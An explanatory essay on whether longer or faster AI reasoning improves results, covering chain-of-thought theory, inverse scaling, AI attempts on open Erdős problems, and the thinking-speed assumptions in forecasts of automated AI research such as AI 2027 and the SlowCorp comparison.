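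Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied which problems a transformer can solve if it may write a number of tokens that depends on the input length, *n*, before it answers.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Can't follow every finite automaton, or tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
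| In proportion to log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still can't solve the network problem |
| In proportion to *n* | Can follow any finite automaton |
| In proportion to a power of *n* | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves among a fixed number of states. For example, it can track five balls while someone swaps the cups that cover them. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, so a very short chain of thought adds little. The last row follows from a proof that each token a transformer writes can simulate one step of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

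The "can't" entries depend on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The "can" entries hold for a slightly idealised transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result that, with written reasoning, a limited-precision model with a fixed number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise take proportionally many layers.

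### A problem that resists parallel work

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems, more parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more steps in sequence. One of their examples is Rule 110, a simple pattern-making procedure. It starts with a row of zeros and ones. To get the next row, each cell looks at itself and its two neighbours. It becomes 0 if the three cells read 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. Starting from 00001, with zeros on either side, the rows are

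00001 → 00011 → 00111 → 01101 → 11111.

Suppose someone wants to know the value of one cell in row 1,000. With a thousand processors, they could compute all the cells of a row at once, but they would have to finish each row before starting the next. Nobody knows a general method that skips most of the rows. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so an efficient shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every program that runs in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such shortcut exists.

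Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the argument. It applies to the hardest cases, so a parallel method may still work for most cases in practice. For instance, a row of zeros stays a row of zeros forever. An approximate answer can also take far fewer steps, and it may be good enough.

They also class mathematical questions as inherently serial, though their argument for this is weaker. School problems have the same structure as a circuit in which each calculation needs the results of earlier ones, and evaluating such circuits is a standard example of a serial problem. But a typical school problem has only a few steps, so a result about problems that grow without limit barely applies to it.

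Experiments cited by Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. On four sets of competition and school mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among the answers from several short chains, with the same total number of tokens. On the science test GPQA Diamond, longer chains kept improving accuracy until they filled the model's context, while the gains from voting levelled off.

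Voting works poorly when only a few parallel chains reach the right answer, because wrong answers get more votes. With a reliable checker, one correct answer is enough. If each attempt at a proof succeeds a third of the time, three parallel attempts produce at least one correct proof 70% of the time. Parallel work can therefore substitute for longer reasoning much better in mathematics with machine-checked proofs than in fields where right answers are hard to identify.

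The theory also shows why tokens per second can overstate serial reasoning. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model whose underlying network has a fixed depth can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited passes. Their proof assumes that the output doesn't grow with the problem, so it doesn't rule out diffusion models that write long reasoning block by block, as DiffusionGemma does. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that writing in parallel hurt DiffusionGemma most on competition mathematics.

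### How much accuracy longer reasoning buys

Between low and maximum effort, Astra gains about 5.5 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index each time its token output doubles. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, o3-preview gained only 1.6 points with each doubling of parallel attempts. The comparison favours longer reasoning over more parallel attempts, but the tests and models differ, and o3-preview had less room to improve.

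Neither gain can continue indefinitely, since a test score can't exceed 100%. Even at a constant gain per doubling, large improvements require many more tokens. At maximum effort, Astra scores 57 with about 52,000 tokens per task. If it kept gaining 5.5 points per doubling, reaching 79 would take four more doublings, or about 830,000 tokens per task. At 45 tokens per second, generating them would take more than five hours.

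Sometimes longer reasoning makes answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% when it reasoned at length. When the distractions were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

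The reasoning texts suggest why. The models tried to use everything in the prompt, considered the simple answer along the way, and then went back to the irrelevant details. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 was mostly unaffected by the probability statements, and with the Python snippets it did better when told to think harder. But it did badly when the question resembled a famous paradox, apparently because it mistook an easy question for a hard one.

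Gema and colleagues let each model choose how long to think, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, from 70% to 30% with five distractions. An answer may be long because the model had already gone wrong, so the drop doesn't prove that the length caused the mistakes. R1 showed no such pattern when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both versions of the experiment, which is stronger evidence that longer reasoning caused the mistakes.

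These are unusual tasks, built to make models fail. On four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but unhelpful facts. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely fixed this.

Training can also help models benefit from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning badly hurt an untrained audio model's performance and gave no clear benefit after standard training. After training that also rewarded good reasoning steps and penalised overthinking, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens. The best length evidently depends on the task and can be very short.

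### Hours and days of work

In 2024, the research organisation METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

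This is partly evidence that humans make better use of long stretches of time, which is how people commonly read it. But the 32 hours were the total for several separate attempts, of which only the best counted, and the experts' attempts lasted eight hours each. The agents were also much weaker than those of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a much harder test. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 important ones that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The models could use programming tools and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

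A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, one in 15 hours and the other in 16. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra's unsuccessful attempts all stopped at the spending limit, not the time limit. A version of Astra that wrote ten times as fast for the same price per token would therefore have got the same score, though it would have found its two proofs and reached the spending limit on its unsuccessful attempts sooner.

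A pricing problem gives a rough idea of what more reasoning would have added. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the researchers calculated the cost of each attempt from Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, nearly twice the budget. The extra money raised the number of solutions from two to three, but the official score leaves out the third, a conjecture Astra disproved for $405.

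The researchers then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets or a different set-up. The table shows all of Astra's results, including those from the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Working time per solution | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are nearly bipartite | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
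| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside dense graphs | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. Whether an attempt succeeded depended far more on the problem than on luck. If Astra solves a problem a third of the time, it has about a 30% chance of failing three times in a row, so a few more attempts might solve one or two of the 56, but probably not many more. In total the researchers spent over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original run, and got three more solutions.

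Astra may have found correct arguments for some of the problems it failed to solve, but run out of money while translating them into Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, its proof took up 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. The agents could delegate work to copies of themselves, so the hours in the table don't measure the length of a single chain of reasoning.

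Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Astra must have failed repeatedly on at least five of the 12 newly solved problems. OpenAI may have succeeded because its unreleased model was better, but it could also have used far more computation. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) gives three hours of "compute time" per proof, but we can't use that figure to measure thinking time without knowing how many chips OpenAI used and how many attempts failed.

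### The dog that thinks a thousand times faster

In a 1993 essay, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. He suggested that running a mind faster won't help it solve a problem if it lacks the concepts the problem requires.

Chain-of-thought theory shows that a simple machine with enough steps can run any program, but this doesn't show that more steps are enough to solve harder problems, because someone has to supply the program. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the transformer's weights to suit the problem in their proof, whereas a model facing an open problem has to find a method with the weights it already has.

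The Erdős test partly supports Vinge. Four models had the same nominal budget as Astra and solved nothing. One of them was Sol, and the extra speed of its Ultrafast version would not have helped within that budget. Nobody tested whether Sol could solve problem 74 with a hundred times the budget.

Sol's failures don't prove that it lacked the necessary concepts, either. In August 2026, thezvi reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Sol and Claude Fable, in ordinary chat sessions, had reproduced one of Astra's new results, the existence of nonsofic groups (a kind of infinite algebraic structure). They could apparently have done so earlier if someone had asked. But Astra's result had given them a considerable hint by showing that the question had an answer within reach.

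Current models sometimes produce what mathematicians would call an insight. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days related techniques solved other important problems. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about their five solutions, pointing out that even a famous problem can be solved with a small change to known methods, and that experts need time to distinguish this from an insight. Vinge's argument is probably right about a mind that lacks what a problem requires, but it can't be used to predict which problems those are.

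### Whether someone who fails in 20 years would fail in 40

In a related argument, a participant in an online discussion of early reasoning models said that if an able person can solve a problem in a month, someone less able who hasn't solved it in 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40. By analogy, a model that has reasoned for a very long time without success should stop benefiting from more time.

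The participant assumed that a person thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day. Twenty years of that comes to about 210 million tokens, which Astra could write in 54 days. Within a few months, a model could therefore go well past the point where a person would have given up.

Another participant objected that going from 20 years to 40 is only one doubling, which would add little even if more reasoning always kept helping. A fairer comparison would be between 100 months and 10,000. Nobody works for 10,000 months, but the time people spend working on problems still varies widely. A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long as a two-hour attempt, or about 15 doublings. People who spend decades on one problem also tend to be unusually able, so their successes don't show how much the time alone contributed.

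Astra's results mostly support the plateau argument. Four of the five problems it solved took less than two days each time, and more attempts on the other 56 solved none of them. Problem 1 is a partial exception, because one of its disproofs took 84 hours and cost more than three times as much as the other. But the researchers' budgets cover only a small part of the disputed range, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions increases with spending.

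One much larger attempt also failed. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. At one token per second and eight hours a day, that is 38 years of human thought. The article doesn't say how many of those tokens belonged to a single line of reasoning, and physicists haven't solved the problem either, so this attempt is a weak test of whether a longer one would work.

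When models solved a problem they had previously failed to solve, a newer model was usually involved. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, although it found a related result. According to djbinder in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November with the help of internal Claude models. Defector adds that the Lean version of the proof passes the software's checks. Neither account gives the number of tokens or hours used, and a mathematician took part, so a better model is only one possible explanation.

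### If a model can solve it, it will be quick

The same discussion included an argument that if a model can solve a problem at all, it will probably solve it sooner than a person. If a model writes 100 tokens per second around the clock, it gets through 300 times as much reasoning per day as a person who thinks at one token per second for eight hours, so it could waste most of that reasoning and still finish first.

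At Astra's 45 tokens per second, the factor is 135, but it falls to about 10 if people think at 10 words per second. Although the size of the lead is uncertain, the Erdős solutions fit the claim. Each would have merited a paper in a high-level journal, which usually takes mathematicians months or years. No solution took Astra more than three and a half days, though Problem 1 dates from 1931.

However, measuring the speed-up by a problem's age exaggerates it. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that a problem open for 50 years may never have had 50 years of attention. Bloom chose mostly problems that mathematicians had worked on seriously, but nobody recorded how many hours they spent.

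Direct comparisons are rarer. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem on which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time. Another mathematician, Abhishek Saha, used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in a day that would previously have taken him weeks. Successes are overrepresented in such accounts because people are less likely to tell journalists about failed attempts.

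The argument also leaves out the problems that a model can't solve, which were the great majority in the Erdős test, and the work of choosing a problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering what the crucial lemmas should state is often much harder than proving them. A model that proves a lemma in an hour saves little time if a person needs a month to come up with it.

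## Speed assumptions in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts that give a speed for automated AI researchers usually put it at 50 to 100 times human speed. These multiples can't be compared directly, because the forecasters disagree about how fast people think. Other forecasts give no speed and count only the total amount of research labour, although 50 times the speed is probably worth much more than 50 times the staff.

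### Fifty times and a hundred times human speed

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed that people think at 100 tokens per minute, which he called a rough order-of-magnitude estimate and compared to an internal monologue. That is 1.7 tokens per second, or 75 words per minute, about half the speed of speech.

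A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. In Aschenbrenner's example, reducing the number of copies to one million raises their speed from about 5 to about 100 times human speed, or 167 tokens per second by his baseline. He expected all 100 million researchers to reach that speed soon afterwards, because they would first work on making themselves faster. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was already about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4, with similar scores on reasoning tests.

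AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. These figures imply that people think at 10 words per second, two and a half times the average reading speed.

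Dean's 500 words per second is about 667 tokens per second, so his "50 times" is four times as fast as Aschenbrenner's "100 times".

### How AI 2027 gets its speeds

Dean expects the leading company to have the computing power of 15 million H100s in the last quarter of 2027 and to use 6% of it to run AI researchers. A larger share would leave too little for their experiments, which get 35%.

The forecast relies on a chip that the company designs for running models, with AI doing much of the design work. The chip has the silicon area of 60 H100s, 17.8 terabytes of HBM and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and it costs $600,000. By Dean's price estimates, the same bandwidth from Nvidia's 2027 chips would cost $3.75 million.

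He then considers two ways of using a thousand of these chips to run a model with 10 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 5 terabytes. If every chip runs its own copy of the weights, it has room for the KV caches of 440 AI researchers, which take up another 11 terabytes. It reads all of this for every token, so each researcher gets

720 TB per second ÷ 16 TB = 45 tokens per second,

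and the thousand chips run 440,000 researchers. At the other extreme, ten chips share one copy of the weights and serve only ten researchers:

7,200 TB per second ÷ 5.3 TB ≈ 1,350 tokens per second.

This arrangement runs only 1,000 researchers in total.

Dean assumed the company would want copies and speed about equally and chose values between these extremes. For example, the same arithmetic gives his first figure if four chips share the weights and serve 300 researchers. The last column of the table uses his baseline of 10 words per second.

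| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Weights | Copies | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 17 |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 22 |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 27 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 32 |

Dean's summary describes a million copies running at 50 times human speed, which would take 2.6 times as many tokens per second in total as his fourth-quarter figures. The summary may describe the very end of the year, after further gains in efficiency. His hardware could probably produce that many tokens, because the company has 2.5 times as many chips as in the first quarter and a model a fifth of the size. If the data read per token shrank in proportion to the model, total output could rise 12.5-fold from the first quarter, and the summary's figures require a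 9.7-fold rise.

Some of the assumptions are generous. With 20,000 tokens of context, the standard formula gives a KV cache of 250 gigabytes per researcher for the model Dean describes. Fitting the caches of 440 researchers on a chip requires each cache to be a tenth of that size, which is roughly the reduction DeepSeek's compression achieves.

Dean also left out most of the delay from exchanging data between chips, and thought it unlikely to change the results much. His model has 250 layers, so with two exchanges per layer it needs 500 per token. At 1.5 microseconds each, the delay that Davies and colleagues assumed for large groups of chips, the exchanges would lower the first-quarter speed from 230 to about 196 tokens per second, but would halve the maximum, from 1,350 to about 670. At the 30 microseconds that Epoch AI gives for a standard exchange on H100s, both speeds would be below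 65 tokens per second.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland used similar numbers to estimate how much faster AI research would go. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), compared three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
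| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | A mix, as after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced them with 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person. They do 50 years of work in one calendar year, but their chips don't get faster. The table therefore spreads the same amount of computation over 50 years.

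The argument starts from SlowCorp because losing speed is easier to imagine than gaining it. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar jump in the other direction, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little therefore has to explain why SlowCorp wouldn't lose much.

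The two jumps in staff differ in size because extra people help less in a large organisation. Greenblatt and Lifland treat a fivefold increase from 800 people as about equal to a 50-fold increase from 4,000:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of 50 for speed also means something different from Dean's, although they took it from AI 2027. Theirs includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, plus an allowance for better coordination and for handing easy work to weaker models. Dividing 50 by 3 leaves a factor of at most about 17 for thinking speed. Dean's 50 is for thinking speed alone, so it would count as 150 by Greenblatt and Lifland's method.

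### Is the comparison symmetric?

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why losing speed might hurt more than gaining it would help. People need time to get started, so in a week they may get much less than a fiftieth of a year's work done. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. Another worry is that companies have already balanced their spending between staff and chips, much as a wheat farmer already uses about the right amount of water. With a hundredth of the water, the farmer would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much would add little. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI, because researchers have kept making progress while their computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

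He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same computers. They could argue that thinking faster wouldn't help them, but they would be wrong if they were in SlowCorp's position. There is no obvious reason to believe that thinking faster stops helping exactly at human speed. This argument is a good reply to anyone who simply assumes it does, but it doesn't estimate how large the gain would be.

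A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a stronger objection. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each employee, more than a researcher could sensibly use with today's methods. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have automated more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would do much better with those methods than with today's. Part of its loss therefore comes from unsuitable methods, and that part is no guide to how much AutomatedCorp would gain. The reader agreed that AutomatedCorp would be faster but found it impossible to guess by how much.

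This objection weakens the estimate of a tenfold gain but does not show that the gain is small. Greenblatt's numbers are intuitions, and AI 2027 uses different ones. For the third quarter of 2027, when AI systems in the scenario become better researchers than any human, Dean lists a 50-fold increase in the pace of AI research, although the AI copies in his forecast think only 27 times as fast as people.

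### Speed against headcount

The difference between speed and staff numbers can be written as

effective labour = speed × headcount^λ,

where λ (lambda) measures how well the work can be divided. If λ is 1, two researchers are worth one researcher at double speed. With Greenblatt and Lifland's 0.3, 50 times the speed counts 50-fold and 50 times the staff only 3.2-fold. Extra staff count for less partly because a thousand teams may make the same discovery a thousand times.

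AutomatedCorp's researchers are both faster and more numerous than NormalCorp's, so its effective labour is about 160 times as large. Greenblatt expects this to speed up progress only 10- to 20-fold, because the amount of computation stays the same. If the same relation between labour and progress held for each advantage separately, and quality didn't change, the extra speed alone would speed up progress 6- to 10-fold and the extra staff alone less than 2-fold.

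A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running each one faster. Dean's two extremes show how much this choice depends on λ. At the fast extreme, each researcher is 30 times as fast, but the company can run only 1/440 as many.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Value of 50 times the staff | Fast arrangement compared with slow one |
|---|---|---|---|
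| 0.3 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for very large teams | 3.2 | 4.8 times as good |
| 0.4 | A reply to readers of their post | 4.8 | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | The AI Futures Model | 7.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.7 | Greenblatt and Lifland, for smaller teams | 15 | 0.4 times |
| 1 | Work that divides perfectly | 50 | 0.07 times |

The company should prefer the thousand fast researchers if λ is below about 0.56, even though they write only a fifteenth as many tokens in total, and the 440,000 slow ones if λ is higher. The value of 0.4 was the harshest penalty its author had heard of, and probably came from studies of software engineering. All these values come from human teams or from judgement. AI copies can share notes and code more easily than people, which might raise λ, but they also tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it.

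The formula may overstate the contribution of both speed and headcount. Doubling a researcher's thinking speed doubles the labour only if nothing else takes time, but coding agents also have to wait for their tools. Another reader of *Slow corporations* suspected that thinking longer about an experiment's design brings sharply diminishing returns until new results arrive.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a fixed exponent on headcount is too optimistic because it implies that a company could progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen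 at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, can raise this ceiling.

The ceiling makes no difference if it rises as fast as the amount of research labour. If it rises more slowly, AI progress may still accelerate, but later, and in the worst case growth settles at a steady rate. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Running the same groups at a standard and a fast token rate would also show how much speed helps.

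### Forecasts without a speed

Aschenbrenner discusses speed and number of copies separately, but he combines them into total research effort when he estimates progress. This treats a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast as equal to 100 ordinary ones. He expects a millionfold increase in effort to make progress ten times as fast. If progress were proportional to effort raised to a single power, that power would be 1/6, since 1,000,000^(1/6) is 10. He also mentions an objection to relying on headcount from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Academics have far fewer chips, but their small contribution may also be because adding people who work separately gains little.

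The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that AI will fully automate coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 authors' previous model did, in large part because it predicts smaller gains in research speed before that point. The model adds up the coding labour of people and AI systems without specifying how fast each AI copy thinks. It then takes roughly the square root of the total to get "serial" labour, the equivalent in faster work. Its median estimate is that AI had raised coding labour 1.8-fold by the start of 2026, equivalent to only a 1.3-fold increase in speed.

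The model then combines serial labour with computation for experiments. If both equal 1 today, the formula has the form

experiments completed = (a × C^−0.155 + (1 − a) × L^−0.155)^(−1/0.155),

where *C* is computation and *L* is serial labour, each after allowing for diminishing returns, and *a* is the weight on computation. Because the exponents inside the brackets are negative, labour can't fully replace computation. With *a* = 0.7, for example, even unlimited labour makes experiments only 10 times as productive. Fifty times the speed gives a 2.6-fold gain, and 50 times the staff a 1.7-fold gain. The model's authors are very unsure of the limit. Their 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. The model also includes "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, which raises progress separately.

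METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses even fewer inputs. If AI systems do a fraction *f* of the work, the model counts human labour *L* as *L*/(1 − *f*), so automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model then raises this to a power below 1 to allow for parallel work, so with an exponent of 0.5, for instance, the 100 would count as 10. The formula has no token rate and in effect treats the automated tasks as taking no human time. In most of METR's 40 simulated futures, AI research reaches 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s.

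### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking would matter much less if experiments and computing power limit the pace of research. A training run doesn't finish sooner because its designer thinks faster, and a company has a limited number of chips. Aschenbrenner himself calls limited computing power the most important bottleneck, and Trammell notes that many experiments consist of steps that have to run in order, so only faster chips or other new technology can shorten them. Small experiments need less computing power, but they may not reveal what works at full size. One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models, because models that small are too weak to show any benefit. If only experiments near the size of the best models are informative, the number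 of those experiments limits progress, and more thought between them adds little.

Aschenbrenner argues that researchers with more time to think would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could reduce the computation used on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. At 100 times human speed, an AI researcher could do a month's worth of checking on an experiment in about seven hours. The colleagues' estimate supports a gain of up to about tenfold, which is far less than the hundredfold increase in speed and can't be repeated once the waste is gone.

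### The forecasts and the speeds of 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, which OpenAI and Cerebras previewed on 13 August 2026, has already passed the speeds in both forecasts. It writes up to 750 tokens per second, or about 560 words. Dean expected 500 words per second at the end of 2027.

| Model or forecast | Copies | Tokens per second | Multiple of 100 tokens per minute | Multiple of 10 words per second |
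|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | unpublished | 45 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Aschenbrenner, "100 times" | 1 million | 167 | 100 | 13 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 | 138 | 17 |
| Dean, fourth quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 | 258 | 32 |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 1 million | 667 | 400 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | unpublished | up to 750 | 450 | 56 |

Dean's hardware estimates have also held up fairly well. He expected Nvidia's main chip of 2027 to read 19.2 terabytes per second, the figure Nvidia now lists for Rubin. He expected Cerebras to reach 34 petabytes per second in 2027, and the company already claims 43.

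The forecasts also assumed hundreds of thousands of copies or more, and there is no evidence that Ultrafast, a limited preview, runs on that scale. At one token per wafer, OpenAI's whole contract with Cerebras would serve about 50,000 users at once, though the real number could be higher. That is a twentieth of Dean's million copies. If λ is 0.3, running a twentieth as many copies would reduce effective labour by only about 60%, so scale may matter less than it seems.

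Ability matters more than speed. Dean's copies are better than the best human researchers by the third quarter of 2027. Sol can't replace a human researcher, and it solved none of the 68 open problems in Epoch AI's Erdős test. In the comparison of companies, Sol would be a fast assistant to NormalCorp's staff, who would still have to choose the problems and judge the results.

Ultrafast may still save OpenAI's own researchers some time. OpenAI says they commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in one working day. That is possible if most of the night goes to running the language model, but not if it goes to training a new one.
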